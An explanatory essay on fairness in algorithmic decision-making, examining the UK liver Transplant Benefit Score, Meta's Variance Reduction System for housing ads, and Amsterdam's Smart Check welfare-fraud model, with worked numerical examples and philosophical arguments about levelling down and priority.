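In the best-known case, American hospitals used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on them than on equally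 ill white patients. Correcting the gap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care next year. One gets all of it. The other has trouble getting time off work to see a doctor and gets $6,000. If a programme accepts anyone with predicted costs above $8,000, a perfect prediction of cost admits the first patient and turns away the second. A test for equal precision across groups would not detect this if it counted a selection as correct whenever the patient's costs exceeded $8,000. If every patient received 60% of the care they needed, cost would rank them correctly, so the harm arises because cost understates need by different proportions for different patients.

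A model's target is the quantity it predicts, and the construct is the quantity the decision-maker wants to know. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue that people who look for discrimination usually inspect a model's inputs, such as age or race, although the target often matters more. The software in Obermeyer's study did not use race as an input. Narayanan and colleagues' own example is how the UK chooses who receives a donated liver.

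### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

Until 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that runs organ donation in the UK, offered each liver to a transplant centre based on the donor's location, and the centre chose a patient by estimated need. A national scheme replaced this system for livers from donors who died of a brain injury, but when a donor dies after their heart stops, a nearby centre still chooses the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims for the change, which are to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

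The charity British Liver Trust describes three goals that the health service considered, and says that each would pick a different person. Need gives priority to the patient who would die soonest. Utility, as transplant doctors use the word, gives priority to the one who would live longest with the liver, and benefit to the one whose life the transplant would extend the most. In the simple case below, where everyone's lifespan is known, the 68-year-old comes first by need, the 25-year-old by utility and the 30-year-old by benefit.

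| Patient's age | Years left without a transplant | Years left with one | Gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 2 | 36 | 34 | 3 |
| 25 | 8 | 40 | 32 | 0 |

The scheme aims at benefit, which it measures with a Transplant Benefit Score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how its developers built two statistical models from the national transplant registry, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. The developers simulated past allocations using each model alone and the two combined, compared the deaths and years of life under each, and chose the combination.

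When a liver becomes available, a computer uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to estimate how long each patient on the list would live without a transplant and how long with this liver. A patient's score is the second number minus the first, so it varies from one liver to another. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if they or their doctors decline, it goes to the patient with the next highest score.

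The score ranks only adults with chronic liver disease or the most common type of liver cancer. Children and people with sudden liver failure have their own priority lists. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a random draw sends about 10% of the livers that reach the main list to adults with other liver conditions, whom the scheme ranks mostly by time waited. In the scheme's first two years, the score decided the offer for 68% of livers from brain-dead donors.

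### What the five-year cap removes

Both predictions stop at five years. Published scores measure how many more days a patient can expect to live within that period with a transplant than without one, so no one can score more than 1,826. The British Liver Trust instead explains the score as the difference between a patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without the transplant. The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

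The last column of the table shows the effect of the cap, which removes one year from the 68-year-old's gain and 31 years from the 30-year-old's. The cap also makes ranking by benefit the same as ranking by need. Everyone in the table would live at least five years with a transplant, so each patient's score is five years minus the time they have left without one, and the patient who would die soonest without a transplant always comes first.

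Real predictions behave almost the same way. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the average patient can expect to live about four and a half of those years, and this figure varies little between patients. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the scheme mostly measures need, which they find ironic because its designers had justified it by its ability to account for survival after the transplant.

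In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that a five-year limit would understate the benefit to younger patients. It also said that time on the list particularly harms people who are starting careers and families.

### The Edinburgh study

Researchers later measured the effect using the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK waiting list. The researchers combined these patients' data with representative synthetic data and calculated the scheme's prediction for each person.

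The two age groups compared were equally ill. The median on the UK's severity score, which uses blood tests, was 56 both for patients aged 60 or over and for those aged 25 to 49. The groups also had equal medians on two severity scores from other countries.

| Median prediction | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of life without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Days of life with one, within five years | 1,599 | 1,573 |
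| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, so nearly all of the gap in scores comes from the prediction that older patients will die much sooner without one. Some older patients could reach a score that would probably get them an offer before they were ill enough to join the list, while many younger patients had to be in the most urgent range to reach it. The researchers found no such priority by age in the United States or in Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs.

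These numbers describe how the score behaves, but they do not prove that the predictions are wrong. If a 65-year-old dies sooner than a 35-year-old with the same blood results, the older patient's need is more urgent, and blood tests alone would miss it. The researchers warn that bias in waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate. Patients leave those data when they receive a transplant, and those who do are often the sickest, so it is hard to know how long they would have lived without one.

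The scheme also made an implausible prediction about cancer. The developers had used separate data for people with and without cancer, and changing a patient's record from no cancer to cancer could raise their predicted survival on the waiting list. The higher prediction lowered their score, and for about three years patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the scheme. NHS Blood and Transplant changed the estimates in October 2022. Unexpected results during that work led staff to examine the year of registration built into the model. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* records a decision to replace the earliest year in the data with the period from 2013 to 2016.

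Patients had difficulty even finding out about the score. Narayanan and colleagues retell a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2023 about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. Meredith learned of the score by accident and found that doctors could not override it and patients could not appeal. Health service staff repeatedly said that Meredith wouldn't understand the explanation. A surgeon's team had built a web page that calculates the score, and Meredith used it to see how much age mattered. The liver specialist Palak Trivedi told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh results suggest that the most urgent younger patients could, but the results support Trivedi's general complaint.

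### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues, some of whom helped build the scheme, compared its first two years with the period before. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant was no worse. The Edinburgh researchers also note that death rates evened out across the age range as livers moved from younger to older patients. By the standard of group parity, which here means similar waiting-list death rates across age groups, the scheme made liver allocation fairer.

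It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the score. Allocation became national the day the score came into use, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing helped by sending livers to regions with many very ill patients. The improvement has also varied. In NHS Blood and Transplant's review of the first 90 months, the share of patients who died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the scheme and between 6% and 12% in the yearly periods since. The pandemic probably explains some of the variation, because four centres temporarily stopped adult transplants.

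Two groups with equal death rates can also lose very different amounts of life. Suppose 100 people like the 30-year-old in the table and 100 like the 68-year-old are waiting, and ten in each group die. The younger group loses 340 years of life and the older group loses 55. This outcome is equal in deaths but very unequal in years lost. NHS Blood and Transplant promised improvements in both, but a score that stops counting at five years mainly helps to reduce deaths.

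### What the review recommended

NHS Blood and Transplant set up a committee to review the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) and asked patients for their views. Seven patient organisations replied together in April 2025, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors typically diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. The organisations asked the committee to reconsider the weight given to age and, now that more data exist, to give more weight to years of life beyond the fifth.

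They also objected that the score leaves out quality of life. It counts only days alive, so it gives no value to ending the suffering of patients who wait for years with conditions that are slow to kill them. One such patient, who received a liver at 46, had been unable to sleep or hold down a job because of constant itching. Another, who received one at 27, had made plans for suicide.

Quality-adjusted life years count quality of life as well as length of life, but they can be unfair to disabled people. Suppose a transplant would give either of two people ten more years. One would live them in full health, and the other has an unrelated disability that the health service rates at 0.7 of full health. The disabled person would gain 7 quality-adjusted life years and the other would gain 10, so the disability counts against the person who has it. A health service could avoid this by counting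 only the symptoms that the transplant would relieve.

The committee recommended a score based on need, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's September 2025 response to a draft of the report. The score would include measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond the current severity score, and would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to appeal and to calculate their own scores. PSC Support welcomed the plan but noted that changes agreed earlier had not been implemented after more than five years. In December 2025, Derek Manas (2025), NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director for transplantation, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the Edinburgh study, would lead its implementation.

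### Would a longer horizon be fairer?

A longer horizon would serve the stated aim of gaining more years of life, but it would also favour younger patients. Of the patients in the table, the 68-year-old ranks above the 30-year-old with any horizon shorter than seven and a half years. Over a whole lifetime, the 30-year-old scores 34 and the 68-year-old scores 5.5. A gap that large would put almost every young patient before almost every old one, including old patients with only weeks to live. The predictions would also be weaker, because they would depend on patients who had their operations decades ago.

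The lifetime score also treats each liver as if it were the last. Suppose the 68-year-old will die before another liver arrives, but the 30-year-old, who has two years left, may get a later one. Treating the older patient first saves more years of life if the younger one's chance of a later liver is above 84%. This is a strong argument for going by need, as long as younger patients get a liver in time. Under the existing score they could wait until they were desperately ill, and the patients' accounts show how much harm the wait can do even to those who survive it.

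Maximin's answer depends on how utility is measured. If utility is the number of years a person has left, the 68-year-old is worse off and should get the liver. If it is the age a person reaches, the 30-year-old is much worse off, because without the transplant they would die at 32 and the older patient at 68. Many people find the second measure more natural for a whole life, and the patient group argued similarly in 2015 that younger people had not yet had the chance to live theirs. Others think that a person who wants to go on living has the same claim at any age.

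Trivedi reported a different complaint from patients, that younger people were often born with liver disease while older ones more often developed it through drinking. Changing the horizon would be a poor response because it would put an older patient with an inherited disease behind a young heavy drinker.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest three remedies: collecting better data, adding a constraint on the ages of the people who receive livers, or leaving age out of the score. They like leaving age out least, because removing a sensitive input often fails to remove the disparity, though they admit it may be the easiest remedy to defend to the public. If the score is meant to measure need, leaving age out seems better than they allow. In the Edinburgh data, patients in the two age groups were equally ill by three measures, so a score based on severity would have treated them about equally.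 Leaving age out would be a mistake only if age makes the same illness more dangerous, and better data could show whether it does.

On 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for hearts from adult donors, as The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports. Children had been waiting five times as long as adults, and the old rules put them behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over. People can disagree with the new rule, but its preference for children is much easier to see than the liver scheme's preference for older patients. Narayanan and colleagues point out that when Allen and colleagues discussed the five-year cap as a limitation in 2024, they did not mention that it lowered the priority of younger patients.

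## Fairness targets in advertising: Meta's housing ads

People can't apply for a flat they never hear about, and Meta's software decides who sees each advertisement on Facebook and Instagram. In 2022 the US government sued the company over how the software chose who saw housing advertisements. The settlement required Meta to meet a numerical fairness target, with an outside reviewer checking the results and a court able to settle disputes. Like the liver score, the target is based on something easier to measure than the benefit people care about.

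### How a neutral advertiser gets a skewed audience

An advertiser on Meta usually sets a budget and a broad audience and leaves the bidding to Meta's software. Whenever there is space to show an ad to someone in that audience, the software runs an auction among the ads competing for that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

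total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's content, including its image and text.

Suppose a letting agent wants to reach men and women equally. The bid is $10 per click, and the quality score is worth 2 cents. If the software predicts that 1.4% of women and 1.2% of men will click, the ad's total value is 16 cents for a woman and 14 cents for a man. If the best rival ad is worth 15 cents for everyone, the agent's ad goes to every woman and no man. In practice, the value of the best rival ad varies from one auction to the next, so the skew is usually milder, but a small difference in predicted clicks can still greatly change who sees an ad.

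Competition can skew an audience even when the predictions are equal. If the software predicts a 1.3% click rate for everyone, the agent's ad is worth 15 cents for any viewer. But if other advertisers want women more, the best rival ad might be worth 17 cents for a woman and 14 cents for a man, and the agent's ad would then go only to men.

Restricting advertisers doesn't prevent this. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations, after which the company limited how advertisers could target ads for housing, jobs and credit. According to Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, US advertisers must label such ads, cannot choose the viewers' gender or age, and cannot target an area with a radius of less than 15 miles. The letting agent would comply with these rules. When Meta introduced its remedy, it acknowledged that people's interests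 and activity could still affect which groups see an ad.

### The target in the settlement

The government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and housing advertisements. It alleged that Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics such as race and sex, and that Meta's own algorithms relied partly on these characteristics to decide who saw an ad. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the suit as the first the United States had filed under the act over algorithmic bias. Meta agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to change who sees housing ads.

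The target compares each group's delivery ratio with its eligible ratio. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions, or showings, of the ad being measured. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all impressions, of any ad, that the eligible audience had in the past 30 days. This audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta in that period. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible, and the men saw 100 ads each and the women 150, the eligible ratio is 40% for men and 60% for women. A group that uses the platform less therefore has a lower target share.

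The settlement's "variance" is not the statistician's variance. It is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, summed over the groups.

Imana and colleagues give an example in which men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but men get 40% of the impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of all impressions would have to move from women to men to match the target.

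Meta calculates the variance for race separately, using four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. Suppose their eligible ratios are 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%, and their delivery ratios are 30%, 20%, 45% and 5%. The variance is again 10%. The variance can be low even when nobody in a small group sees the ad. If Hispanic users have an eligible ratio of 8% and none of them see it, the variance can be as low as 8%.

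Meta had to bring only a share of its housing ads within a limit, and that share rose in stages. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) lists the required shares, and the table gives the main ones.

| Variance allowed | Ads with over 1,000 impressions, by April 2023 | The same ads, by December 2023 | Ads with 300 or more impressions, by December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
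| Sex, up to 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Race, up to 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Race, up to 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. It had no data on individual viewers, so it created an artificial dataset covering ten days of delivery to test the method. According to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and saw no cost data.

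### Raising and lowering the bid

Once enough people have seen a housing ad, VRS measures its variance and starts multiplying the advertiser's bid by a number that can differ between viewers. In the letting agent's first auction, raising the bid by 10% for men lifts the ad's total value from 14 cents to 15.2, so it beats the rival ad and men start to see it. Lowering the bid by 10% for women cuts the value from 16 cents to 14.6, so women stop seeing it. Both changes increase men's share of the impressions, but only the higher bid shows the ad to more men.

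A machine-learning model chooses between raising and lowering. Meta trained it on past data to predict which adjustment will reduce the variance, given the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer. Meta does not give the model the viewer's race or sex, but like the census model that Wilms and Heitz examined, it can treat groups differently without group membership as an input.

Meta still needs to know each viewer's group to measure the variance. It uses the gender that users report and estimates race from surname and ZIP code. It counts a person in the most likely racial group if the probability for that group is at least 50%. It then adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the multiplier or how much it costs them.

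### What happened when researchers bought ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad for 24 hours on a budget of $20, once with a housing label, which should turn VRS on, and once without. None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta can reject a housing ad that lacks the label. The researchers chose ads they expected to skew, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service.

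For each audience, the researchers uploaded a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and inferred race from location. They tested six ads separately for race and gender, on three audiences each, which made 36 pairs.

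Without VRS, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 race pairs. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender needed less correction, since 15 of the 18 ads were within 5% without VRS.

The baseline for this comparison is partly circular. Only Meta knows the true eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that ran with VRS, and those ads were bound to come out close to it. But a separate check supports the estimate of 42%. Meta matched more of the white voters on the lists to accounts than of the Black voters, which left an audience about 43% Black.

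The change was large for the hair product ad, whose audience was 60% to 65% Black without VRS and 43% to 44% Black with the housing label. The formula treats a skew towards Black users the same as a skew towards white users, so VRS would apply the same correction to a housing ad that happened to reach mostly Black renters. A welfare function that gives priority to people with less access to housing would not do that.

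Meta later applied VRS to job and credit ads, although no court required it to, and announced this in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55% to 60% Black and its variance stayed above 10%. They tested only one ad on three audiences, but the result suggests that the voluntary version was much weaker.

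Enabling VRS cut the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost per person by 12%. For the hair product, both groups being compared lost viewers in four of the six pairs. The two copies of an ad had to run on different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Rivals' bids may therefore explain part of the difference in any one pair, but they are less likely to explain the average difference over 36 pairs.

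The researchers then tried a simpler method. They divided the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the total with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. They don't offer it as a finished solution, because equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions and advertisers often don't know who is in which group. Meta could split budgets for them using its own estimates, but it would then be sorting people by estimated race before showing them a housing ad. That uses race more openly than VRS does, so it might be harder to defend in court.

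### Passing the test without helping anyone

Meta seems to have met the terms of the settlement. *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* records the department's conclusion that VRS would substantially reduce the variances, and quotes a US attorney who said the resolution set a new standard. Austin reports that the reviewer twice confirmed compliance in 2023, and adds that Meta could not wait for experts to agree on what fairness in advertising means. Imana and colleagues accept that VRS reduces variance, but they criticise the target because a company could meet it in three ways that do little for the people the target is supposed to help.

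Because the variance is calculated from impressions instead of people, it can be zero even when an ad reaches far more men than women. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have equal shares of the impressions, so with equal eligible ratios the variance is zero. Repeat showings have some value, because people scroll past ads they might have wanted to see, but the hundredth showing to the same woman can't have much. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

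The target also counts every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta had to bring 81% of larger housing ads within 10% on race, so it could have left out the biggest 19%. To estimate the effect, Imana and colleagues analysed about 33,000 political ads from 2024, assuming that housing ads vary in size similarly. The largest 19% had 79% of all impressions, compared with about 19% for a random 19% of ads. If Meta had left out the largest 39% under the 5% limit, 90% of impressions would have been left out. Nobody has shown that Meta did this, and the Justice Department said that VRS would operate on all housing ads. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would remove the possibility with little extra effort.

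Finally, variance depends only on each group's share of the impressions, so the total can fall by 90% without changing the variance.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for the advocacy group Upturn, adds that VRS does not protect against discrimination on a combination of race and gender. Suppose an audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and the ad goes only to Black women and white men. Half the impressions go to each race and half to each gender, so both variances are zero even though no Black men or white women see the ad.

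### When fairness makes people worse off

Suppose an ad with a $20 budget reaches 700 women and 300 men once each, at 2 cents per person, and the eligible audience has equal shares of women and men. Each additional man costs 3 cents to reach, because the ad has to beat stronger competing ads. The table compares some ways of changing the audience.

| Plan | Women reached | Men reached | Variance | Cost |
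|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness target | 700 | 300 | 20% | $20 |
| Cut women to the men's level | 300 | 300 | 0% | $12 |
| Equal reach on the same budget | 460 | 460 | 0% | $20 |
| At least 400 of each, same budget | 550 | 400 | 8% | $20 |
| Nobody loses, variance 10% | 700 | 467 | 10% | $25 |
| Nobody loses, equal reach | 700 | 700 | 0% | $32 |

The plan that reaches 300 women and 300 men is an example of levelling down, since 400 women stop seeing the ad and no additional men see it. It scores as well on parity as the plan that reaches 460 of each because, as in the loan example, a parity target doesn't specify who loses.

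The philosopher Derek Parfit made levelling down a standard objection to egalitarianism in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* Blinding sighted people would remove the inequality between them and blind people. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself seems committed to saying this would be better in at least one way, though it helps nobody. The priority view avoids the problem because blinding sighted people does not benefit blind people.

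Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell apply the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that many methods achieve parity by making the better-off group, or even every group, worse off, and that researchers have adopted strict equality by default without the analysis needed to justify it.

Egalitarians have several replies. One is that a change can be better in one way and much worse overall, so an egalitarian can care about equality and still refuse to blind anyone. Larry Temkin, who has defended this position at length, also denies that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. For instance, many people think it is bad if the wicked do better than the good, even if changing that would benefit nobody. These replies defend egalitarianism as a theory, but an egalitarian still has to reject the plan that reaches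 300 of each when it is possible to reach 460 of each.

Another reply is that discrimination is wrong because of how it treats people, whatever the outcome. On this view, a landlord who shows a flat only to white applicants wrongs the others, and would stop wronging them by withdrawing the flat, even though nobody would then get a home. This is a reasonable account of what discrimination law forbids but a poor one of what a settlement should aim for, since the government presumably wanted more people to hear about housing.

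The best reply to the levelling-down objection is that an ad can be for something scarce. Suppose there is one flat and everyone who sees the ad has the same chance of getting it. If 700 women and 300 men see it, the chance that a man gets the flat is 30%. If 300 of each see it, that figure rises to 50%, and an individual man's chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 600. The men gain from the smaller audience, and the plan looks like levelling down only because the table counts viewers instead of homes. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift have made the general point about goods whose value to one person depends on how much others have. The reply doesn't work for every ad. The U.S. Department of Justice's text of the settlement also covers mortgages and home insurance, and a lender can usually serve another customer without turning one away. For those ads, cutting the number of women to 300 helps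 nobody.

### A rule that no group may lose

The obvious repair is to add a constraint to the target:

minimise variance, where every group's reach is at least what it would have been without the system.

This rules out any levelling down. Meta could estimate what each group would have had by running a small part of each campaign without VRS, much as Imana and colleagues did from outside the company.

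On a budget of $20, the only plan in the table that satisfies the rule is the original one, because reaching more men would mean reaching fewer women. Reducing the variance to 10% takes another $5, and equal reach takes another $12. At present the advertiser bears this cost by reaching fewer people for the same money. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta should share the cost, for example by changing how it scores or prices ads for housing and jobs. The extra cost may be smaller than in the table if an organisation starts well inside the Pareto frontier, and the success of budget-splitting suggests that VRS does.

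The rule also protects advantages that nobody earned. The 700 women see the ad because the software predicted slightly more clicks from them, which does not obviously entitle all of them to keep it. The rule forbids the plan that reaches 460 women and 460 men, because 240 women would lose the ad while 160 men gained it, though some people would call that plan fair.

A weaker rule would reject a plan only if the same money could reach more people in one group and no fewer in any other. It would exclude reaching 300 women and 300 men but permit reaching 460 of each. Mittelstadt and his co-authors instead propose a minimum rate for every group, so that the designer aims to raise the worse-off above it and doesn't measure the gap between groups. With a minimum of 400 people in each group, the same $20 reaches 550 women and 400 men, a total of 950, compared with 920 under equal reach. A minimum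 seems the better choice where the good isn't scarce, though someone still has to decide where to set it.

Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that total impressions not fall, but the requirement works only together with their other recommendation, to count people. Otherwise, after cutting women to 300, the system could spend the remaining $8 showing the ad again to people who had already seen it, and total impressions would return to 1,000.

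### After court oversight ended

Meta's duty to meet the coverage targets ended when the settlement expired on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said whether VRS still adjusts the bids on housing ads. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's November 2025 record of the court docket showed no filing after January 2023. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse, the latest revised in December 2024.

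The limits on advertisers, which began before the case, were still in Meta's rules a few weeks before the term ended, and the housing label remained after it ended. On 29 July, Meta told developers that new housing campaigns with few targeting restrictions would by default use Advantage+ Audience, which gives Meta's software more control over who sees an ad (Farah and Jain, 2026, *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0*). Developers who set narrower audiences must explicitly choose whether to use it. Neither this announcement nor Meta's page on the housing label mentions VRS.

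The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's ads, so the company could face a new case if its delivery discriminates. But the government would have to notice the discrimination, and the regular reports that would have alerted it were a condition of the settlement. Outsiders can still run the paired test, which needs only an advertising account and $20 per ad. If the labelled and unlabelled copies of the hair ad now reached similar audiences, that would be good evidence that Meta had turned the system off.

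## Fairness after a model is deployed

A model that satisfies a fairness rule on past data can stop satisfying it within months of deployment, even if nobody changes the model. The people it is used on may differ from the people in the data. Applicants may change their behaviour once they know how the decisions work. Each decision can also affect someone's later prospects, as when a default makes the next loan harder to get.

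### When the population differs

Suppose a city tests a model that picks benefit applications for investigation. In the test data, 60% of group X's applications and 40% of group Y's are valid. The model wrongly flags 20% of the valid applications in X and 30% of those in Y, so in each group it wrongly flags 12 of every 100 applications. But the test data came from cases that staff already found suspicious. Among all applications, 90% are valid in each group. If the model's error rates stay the same, it wrongly flags 18 of every 100 applications in X and 27 in Y.

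### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department built a model called Smart Check to decide which benefit applications its investigators should examine. Investigators have limited time. They can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced, and an investigation may delay payments. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

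The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, to score how likely the application was to deserve investigation. It did not use gender, nationality or age. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an employee, who checked whether it needed investigating. Other staff made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

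The city wanted wrongful flags to fall evenly across groups. It measured them as a share of everyone in each group, so its target differed from equal false positive rates.

In 2022 the city ran the first version on eleven months of recent applications. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and described strong bias against migrants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. When the city examined its caseworkers in the same way, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

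| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongful flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongful flags, as a share of sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongful flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. Equal results on the city's own measure could also have left a disparity between the groups. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, non-Dutch people with sound applications would still have faced a 35% chance of a flag, compared with 26% for Dutch people.

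To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. The developers can count each non-Western problem case as 0.83 of a case and each non-Western cleared case as 1.25, and swap these weights for Western applicants. With these weights, each group is half problem cases and half cleared ones, so the model gains little accuracy from facts that only stand in for nationality.

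Reweighting nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the test data. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not know this because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. According to the journalists' analysis, it also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed.

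Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of live applications deserve investigation, and that deserving and undeserving applications each look the same in both sets. A score of 0.56 then means a chance of only about 9%, and the city would need a cut-off of about 0.94 to select applications with a true chance of 56%. The city could also have avoided the problem by investigating a fixed number of applications, those with the highest scores, because a ranking does not depend on the overall level of the scores.

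The reversal is harder to explain. Non-Dutch applicants resemble group Y in the earlier example because fewer of their applications in the data were sound. A rise in the share of sound applications should therefore have added more wrongful flags for them than for Dutch applicants. Something else must also have differed, perhaps the applicants' circumstances or the way staff judged the flagged cases. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

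### Why the city stopped

In March 2022, before the pilot began, the city's Participation Council advised it to abandon the model. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council called it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

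The council's distrust fits a wider pattern. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept faster decisions by AI. Non-recipients overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal did little to increase trust.

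In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the work had cost about €535,000.

The city gave a more favourable account of the pilot than the journalists did, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about performance is hard to reconcile with the journalists' figures. The claim about bias is more plausible, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for detecting bias. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the gap would be 22%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With 160 and 195 wrongful flags in the same groups, that probability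 would be less than 4%.

At the lower rates, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. At the pilot's pace, that would have taken a year or more. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. But the test could have harmed applicants, since a flag in the live system could lead to a real investigation.

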